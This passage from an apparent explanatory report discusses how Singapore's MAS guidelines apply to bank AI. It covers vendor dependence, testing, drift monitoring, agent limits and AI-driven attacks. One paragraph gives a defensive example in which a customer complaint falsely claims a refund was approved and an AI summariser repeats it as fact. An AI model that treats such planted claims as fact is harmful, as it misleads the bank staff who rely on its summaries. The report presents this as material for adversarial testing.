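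If the bank takes 10 minutes to switch to a fallback each time, the model causes two hours of payment downtime and the total is three hours, which is within the limit. If each switch takes 20 minutes, the model causes four hours of downtime and the total rises to five, which is over the limit. The bank therefore needs both a fallback and a reliable idea of how long the switch takes, which it can get only by practising.

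The fallback must also handle the volume of work. If the bank processes 20,000 payments an hour and one employee can check 30 in that time, it would need about 670 people to replace the model. Manual checks might be adequate for a few loan applications, but payments would need an automatic fallback, such as a rule that blocks large transfers to new payees. A simple rule like this will miss some fraud and block some honest customers, so the bank should decide in advance how much extra error it will accept and for how long.

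If a firm uses two model providers that each have 99.9% availability and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. Independence is hard to establish in the AI market, however, so adding a second provider may not solve the problem.

### When many institutions use the same model

Two vendors may build their products on the same language model or rent computers from the same cloud provider, in which case one failure can stop both. In the AI model risk paper, MAS raised the concern that several financial institutions, and even their vendors, may depend on common models. In paragraph 8.1.2 of the 2021 Guidelines, MAS tells institutions to map their internal and external dependencies and look for single points of failure. A bank can do this for AI only if its vendors disclose whose models they use.

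Even a complete map of a bank's suppliers covers only that bank. If ten banks choose ten different vendors that all rely on the same model, each bank may think it has chosen independently. All ten could lose service at once, or misjudge the same kind of customer for months. A regulator is better placed to notice this shared dependence because it can compare institutions.

Asia-Pacific financial regulators have met cloud providers twice a year since April 2023 in the Financial Sector Cloud Resilience Forum. Finextra's *Apac regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise* describes the forum's members as regulators and cloud providers, so a model developer that does not run a cloud would presumably not be a member.

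### Four responses to vendor secrecy

After signing, the institution should ensure that the third party maintains a high standard of care in protecting data and keeping systems resilient (paragraph 3.4.3). MAS does not mention the accuracy of the provider's answers. By 2024, most of the banks it reviewed had gone further by extending their controls for in-house AI to third-party AI as far as practicable. They were also exploring four measures to address the additional risks of third-party AI.

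One was compensatory testing, in which the bank tests the model rigorously on various datasets and scenarios to make up for what the vendor will not disclose. A lender could submit pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality and compare the results. This can reveal bias without access to the training data, but testing cannot show whether the vendor trained the model on personal data without permission, and it may miss faults the bank did not think to test for.

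Banks were also developing contingency plans that used backup systems or manual processes to deal with failures, unexpected behaviour and the end of vendor support. Unexpected behaviour is the hardest to plan for, because a model that gives bad answers may not trigger an outage alarm. The bank needs to decide what error rate would make it switch to the fallback.

Banks were also adding contract clauses that covered performance guarantees, data protection, the right to audit, and a duty to tell the bank when a vendor introduces AI into an existing product. Some clauses barred the vendor from adding AI without the bank's agreement. These clauses would address the problem of office software that gains an AI assistant after purchase. A large bank can probably negotiate them more easily than a small payment company, which may have to accept a vendor's standard terms.

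Finally, banks were training staff, and they were surveying vendors about whether their products used AI and how they developed it. A survey takes little effort and can help fill gaps in the AI inventory, but the bank relies on what the vendor tells it. MAS described all four measures as approaches that banks were exploring and did not report how well they worked.

### Third-party AI in the 2025 draft and the 2026 text

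MAS carried several of these measures into the 2025 draft AI guidelines. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, MAS would expect institutions to carry out due diligence, obtain contractual protections, plan for contingencies and maintain ongoing oversight. Relying on a vendor, a cloud service or an open-source model would not reduce an institution's accountability. Hogan Lovells noted that the draft also called for adequate controls against third-party cybersecurity problems and service disruptions.

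ASIFMA objected most strongly to the scope. The draft covered AI that an institution buys, AI that a supplier uses in its own work, and services to which a supplier later adds AI. Since most suppliers will eventually use some AI, ASIFMA feared a "massive expansion" of the services that need AI governance. Most of its members wanted to limit the expectations to AI that the institution buys. They argued that an institution should not have to meet life cycle obligations for AI that it does not configure or manage and that runs entirely inside a supplier's systems.

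The objection is strong for a cleaning company that plans its rotas with AI, but much weaker for a call centre that uses AI to summarise customers' complaints for the bank. The bank may not have bought or configured that AI, but a wrong summary could lead it to reject a valid complaint. In paragraph 3.4.1 of the 2021 Guidelines, MAS had already declined to judge whether a risk matters by the type of contract. A test based on the effect on customers and operations would exclude the cleaning company's AI but still cover the call centre's.

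ASIFMA also raised practical problems with paragraph 4.11 of the draft, on third-party AI. Vendors change their products often and without notice, which makes each update hard to assess. ASIFMA wanted notification duties to focus on general-purpose AI providers with which the institution has a direct contract. It also suggested limiting the whole paragraph to high-impact services and those that vendors explicitly market as AI tools for advisory or customer-facing use. Relying on marketing seems unwise, because a vendor could avoid scrutiny by not advertising its product as AI.

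The draft called for compensatory testing where vendors made inadequate disclosures, and ASIFMA asked what "inadequate" meant. The question is fair because almost every commercial model vendor withholds something. One workable answer would be to judge disclosure by how the bank uses the model, since it may need far more information about a model that screens borrowers than about one that drafts meeting notes.

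ASIFMA argued that providers should remain accountable for what they control and should supply attestations and certifications to support this. It wanted the division of responsibility to depend on how the institution deploys the AI, as it does for cloud services. A bank that runs a model on its own servers controls far more than one that subscribes to a finished product. This is a sensible way to divide tasks, but MAS supervises the bank and may have no authority over a model developer abroad. If MAS let the bank pass its accountability to such a developer, it could have nobody to question.

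MAS's 2026 AI guidelines keep institutions accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The word "operate" suggests that MAS did not accept the proposal to cover only procured AI. Making institutions accountable does not by itself settle which updates a vendor must announce or how much disclosure is adequate. In its general reply to the consultation, MAS left institutions to work out how to meet its expectations, so each bank would have to decide much of this for itself.

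The life cycle controls do not apply until October 2028, but the practical deadline is earlier for contracts that run past that date. A bank that signs a three-year agreement with a model vendor in December 2026 will still be bound by it in late 2029. If the agreement leaves out notification and audit rights, the bank may have to ask for them later, when it has less bargaining power.

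## Building, testing and changing AI systems

Whether a bank buys or builds a model, it has to decide when the model is good enough to use and what to check when the model changes. Sections 5, 6, 7 and 13 of the 2021 Guidelines cover these decisions for ordinary software. In paragraph 6.5.1 of the AI model risk paper, MAS observed that banks usually based their controls for launching AI on existing technology risk guidelines, and a footnote there cites the 2021 Guidelines.

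### Requirements, tests and sign-off

An institution should divide a system's development into phases, from planning to acceptance, and define the controls for each (paragraph 5.4.1). It should build security into every phase instead of adding it at the end. The security requirements should at least cover matters such as access, confidentiality, activity logs and error handling.

The institution should also write down what the system has to do (paragraph 5.5.1) and ensure that test cases cover every requirement (paragraph 5.7.2). Suppose a bank waives an account fee for customers who hold at least S$3,000. Testers can enter balances of S$2,999 and S$3,000 and know which one should incur the fee. If a result is wrong, developers correct the code and run regression tests, which check that the correction has not broken anything else. They should fix major problems before launch, and the relevant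 stakeholders should sign off the test report.

An independent quality assurance function should check that the project complied with the institution's policies and standards (paragraph 5.8.2). This check may reveal that a team skipped a test, but a team can follow every procedure and still produce a poor model. Paragraph 5.8.1 is more useful for AI, because MAS tells institutions to define at the planning stage what quality they expect and how they will measure it. A bank could set a maximum error rate for a chatbot at this stage, although MAS gives no such example.

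### Code, releases and security tests

Institutions should review and test open-source and other third-party code before they integrate it, and keep track of vulnerabilities reported later (paragraphs 6.1.3 and 6.1.4). This works well for the software that runs an open-source model, but less well for the model's weights, because no reviewer can read billions of numbers as if they were code. Scanning a downloaded model for known malware also doesn't test whether its answers are accurate.

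Institutions that automate software releases should still separate development, testing and release (paragraph 6.3.2). No single individual should be able to write code, compile it and move it between environments (paragraph 7.6.1). Banks in the 2024 review were exploring AI coding assistants. If a developer accepts an assistant's code and a second AI tool approves and releases it, no other person has checked the work, even though no individual has performed every step. Human review therefore seems necessary to meet the purpose of paragraph 7.6.1, at least for important systems.

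Before a change goes live, the institution should analyse its likely effects, test it and have a board of business and IT managers approve it. It should also make a backup and plan how to restore the previous version (paragraph 7.5.5). Restoring an AI system takes more than a copy of the code, and the banks that MAS reviewed also kept versions of the data, settings and trained weights.

Section 13 of the Guidelines covers scans for known weaknesses, penetration tests, and exercises in which a team imitates an attacker. Annex A describes ways to test an application's security, such as examining its code, probing it while it runs, and "fuzzing", which feeds it random data to expose coding errors. Random data is unlikely to reveal much about a language model, because the most harmful inputs are often well-written sentences. A customer could falsely claim in a complaint that the bank has approved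 a full refund, and an AI summariser might repeat this as fact. An attack exercise could include such messages, and some banks ran similar adversarial tests on their models.

### Secure, available and wrong

These controls are mostly designed for systems whose correct behaviour a bank can specify in advance, and whose failures are defects, breaches or outages. The fee calculator is such a system, but a credit model estimates whether someone will repay, and some estimates will be wrong even if the code contains no mistake. The bank cannot fix each wrong estimate as it would fix a bug, so it has to decide how many errors it can accept and of what kind.

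MAS wrote in its AI model risk paper that banks used standard development processes to ensure that an AI application was "secure, free from error and performed as intended". Even a useful credit model with no known coding errors will make some wrong predictions. The 2021 Guidelines tell institutions to choose an acceptable rate of wrong answers only in the paragraph on biometric login.

A bank can write an accuracy target into its requirements, and a careful bank would. It would then have to test the system against that target. But the 2021 Guidelines do not explain how to choose representative test data, compare results for different groups of customers, or notice that accuracy has fallen since launch.

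### What banks checked before launching AI

The banks in the 2024 review had added checks for all of these. They expected training and test data to represent the conditions where the model would be used, including periods of stress. A lender with records only from years of low unemployment would not know how its model behaves in a recession. Banks also tested models on data from outside the training period, because a model can memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones.

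Most banks made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Some required them to build a simpler "challenger" and show how much better the complex model performed. If the improvement is tiny, the bank may prefer the simpler model because its staff can explain it.

The right measure of performance depends on the model's purpose. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. A bank that wants to catch as much fraud as possible should focus on the fraud its model misses, even if it stops more legitimate payments as a result. Banks also compared results across groups of customers, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

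All the banks had added explainability to their development standards. Some explanation methods show which inputs matter most to a model overall, and others show which inputs drove one decision. SHAP, a common method, can do both by dividing a prediction among the inputs according to their contributions. LIME trains a separate model to explain a single case. A loan officer could use either method to tell an applicant that low income was the main reason for a refusal. LIME's explanation may be wrong, however, if the separate model imitates the original poorly.

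Most banks formally assessed the fairness of AI uses that significantly affected individuals. They listed protected attributes such as gender, race and age, and checked whether the model used them or close substitutes. Where necessary, they measured whether the model's decisions systematically disadvantaged a group and justified any protected attribute they kept. Deleting race from the data would not ensure fairness, because a model might infer it from a customer's name or neighbourhood.

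Validators then assessed whether the model was suitable. One bank required independent validation for all AI, while most others reserved it for uses with a higher materiality rating and had fellow developers review the rest. Independent validation goes further than quality assurance under Section 5.8, because a validator can conclude that a model is not good enough even if the team followed every rule. Developers may find it harder to say this about a model built by someone in their own reporting line.

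Generative AI was harder to test because many tasks have no single right answer. More advanced banks tested the language model alone, then on the bank's own tasks, and finally as part of the whole system. They also built their own test sets. MAS gave the example of a tool that summarises customer complaints. A model may do well on general summaries but badly on one bank's customer complaints, which are not public. The bank can build a test set from its own records or ask experts to write good summaries to compare with the model's.

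### Illustration: testing a complaint summariser

The figures in this example are invented. A bank wants fewer than 3% of its AI summaries of complaints to contain a serious error, such as leaving out what the customer wants or inventing a fact that could change the decision. Reviewers compare 500 summaries with the original complaints and find serious errors in 10 summaries, or 2%.

The summariser's error rate in the test was below the bank's 3% limit, but another 500 complaints might produce a different result. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method, runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, which is roughly the range of true error rates compatible with the test. Because this range includes 3%, the test does not establish whether the summariser meets the limit.

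The bank could test more cases. If it found 24 serious errors in 1,200 summaries, the rate would still be 2%, but the interval would run from about 1.3% to just under 3%. It could also improve the summariser and test it on 500 new complaints, allowing at most seven errors. It should choose the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good may pass by luck.

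The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future complaints. If all 500 were in English, the result is weak evidence of performance on complaints in Mandarin.

If the bank handles 2,000 complaints a month, a 2% error rate means about 40 serious errors. Banks in the 2024 review kept people involved when they used generative AI for decisions, but a person who reads only the summary will not notice what it leaves out. Reading every complaint in full would use up most of the time the summaries save. As a reasonable compromise, the bank could require staff to read the original before they reject a complaint, and to check a random sample of the others.

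### Monitoring for drift

A model can also get worse after launch without anyone changing it. The AI model risk paper distinguishes data drift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. It names the population stability index (PSI) as a common measure of how far a population has shifted. To calculate it, a bank divides the population into groups and adds up the following for each group:

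(current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. As an illustration, suppose the mix of a lender's applicants shifts as follows:

| Applicants | Original share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Self-employed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Gig workers | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
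| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A bank should set its threshold for the population stability index (PSI) according to the harm a shift could do, and not just copy the usual figure. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change. If the share of gig workers among the people a model assesses rises from 20% to 30%, the PSI for gig workers and everyone else is only about 0.05. But if the model is wrong for 15% of gig workers and 5% of everyone else, its overall error rate rises from 7% to 8%.

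The PSI misses some kinds of drift. It stays at zero if gig workers start to default more often but the shares don't change. MAS lists the characteristic stability index as a measure of concept drift, but lenders usually calculate it by applying the same formula to a single input, so it can miss this change too. The bank also needs to compare predictions with actual repayments, though a problem may take a year or more to show up there.

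Some banks set several thresholds. The first gave an early warning, and higher ones led the bank to retrain or rebuild the model. A few had kill switches for critical uses such as trading. Some also let fraud models update automatically, because scammers keep changing their methods. This is hard to reconcile with Section 7.5 of the 2021 Guidelines, under which people should approve each change beforehand. To address this, the banks restricted what could change automatically, for example by allowing retraining on newer data but not a new model design, and monitored these models more strictly.

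### When a vendor updates the model

A bank can test an ordinary software patch before applying it, as paragraph 7.4.2 recommends. But the vendor of a hosted model can change it without the bank installing anything. Most banks had arranged for vendors to notify them of new versions, but MAS noted that a vendor may not announce changes it considers immaterial.

MAS distinguished fundamental changes to a model's design or training technique, which may call for in-depth revalidation, from retraining on recent data, which may need only a performance check. A bank often cannot tell which of these a vendor has done. A more practical trigger is whether the change could alter the answers. One workable scheme would be:

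| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model or will not explain what changed | Repeat all tests and revalidate in line with the materiality rating |
| The vendor retrains or adjusts the same model | Repeat all tests; revalidate if results get worse |
| The bank changes its instructions, filters or reference documents | Repeat the tests that the change could affect and a sample of the rest |
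| The vendor changes only its billing page | No model test |

To catch unannounced changes, the bank could run a fixed set of complaints through the summariser every week. A small set will reveal only large changes. With 50 cases, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% means one extra error on average, which could easily be chance.

When the bank tests a new version, it should compare individual cases as well as totals. Two versions could each make 10 serious errors in 500 summaries but fail on different complaints, and the new version's errors might be more harmful. The bank can return to the old version only while the vendor still offers it, so it should finish testing before the vendor withdraws that version.

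### Life cycle controls in the 2025 draft and the 2026 text

In its 2025 draft AI guidelines, MAS proposed to turn much of this practice into expectations for all financial institutions. Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft included controls over the AI life cycle, proportionate to the assessed materiality of the risks.

Proportionality matters most for minor internal tools. A team that uses AI to tidy its meeting notes can learn what the tool gets wrong by checking a few dozen examples in an afternoon, and does not need a 500-case test.

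In the 2026 AI guidelines, MAS lets institutions tailor their approaches to their own risk profiles, according to Xinhua. A bank can therefore set a stricter error limit for loan refusals than for research summaries. Two banks could also set different limits for the same kind of decision, and a supervisor would have to judge whether each bank's reasons were good enough.

The industry toolkit of March 2026 gives institutions more detailed help. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed it under Project MindForge, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Its main part is an Operationalisation Handbook, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes as detailed, practical guidance. The handbook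 draws on case studies from participating institutions, and the toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents.

The Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI four days later. Rajah & Tann Asia noted that MAS was still reviewing feedback on its draft guidelines at the time. Institutions should therefore check the advice in both handbooks against the final version.

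### AI agents and AI-driven attacks

Agents are harder to test because they carry out a series of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. A bank therefore needs to test whole tasks as well as single answers.

The access controls in Section 9 of the 2021 Guidelines suit agents fairly well. Staff should have only the access their work requires, no one person should be able to perform sensitive functions alone, and the institution should monitor the accounts that software uses. A bank could apply these principles to a refund agent by letting it read transactions and pay refunds of up to S$50, and having a person approve anything larger. The bank would also need a daily limit on total refunds, because 10,000 mistaken refunds of S$50 would cost S$500,000, and rolling back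 the agent's software would not recover the money.

Under Singapore's national framework for agents, organisations should similarly not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, according to MDDI, the digital ministry. In July 2026, MAS proposed safeguards specific to finance, under which agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

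The 2026 AI guidelines apply to all forms of AI, as Tan reported, so they cover agents even before MAS's planned 2027 consultation. In November 2026, MAS's chairman announced three national AI missions for finance, one of which concerns safe transactions by agents (Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). Banks that deploy agents before MAS issues the new guidance will have to set many of the limits themselves.

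Attackers can also use AI. In July 2026, MAS and the banking association formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce to strengthen the sector's collective defences. The 2021 Guidelines are better suited to this risk than to other AI risks because security was their main purpose, but some of the intervals they set may now be too long. Internet-accessible systems should undergo penetration testing at least once a year and after major changes (paragraph 13.2.4). If AI helps attackers find and exploit a new flaw within days, the flaw could stay open for months between yearly tests.

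MAS expects institutions to apply security patches within a time that reflects how critical the patch and the system are (paragraph 7.4.1), but it sets no fixed deadline. Faster attacks would justify faster patching, but a hurried patch can cause an outage. A bank that cuts its patching time from a month to two days will need automated regression tests and a rollback procedure that its staff have practised.
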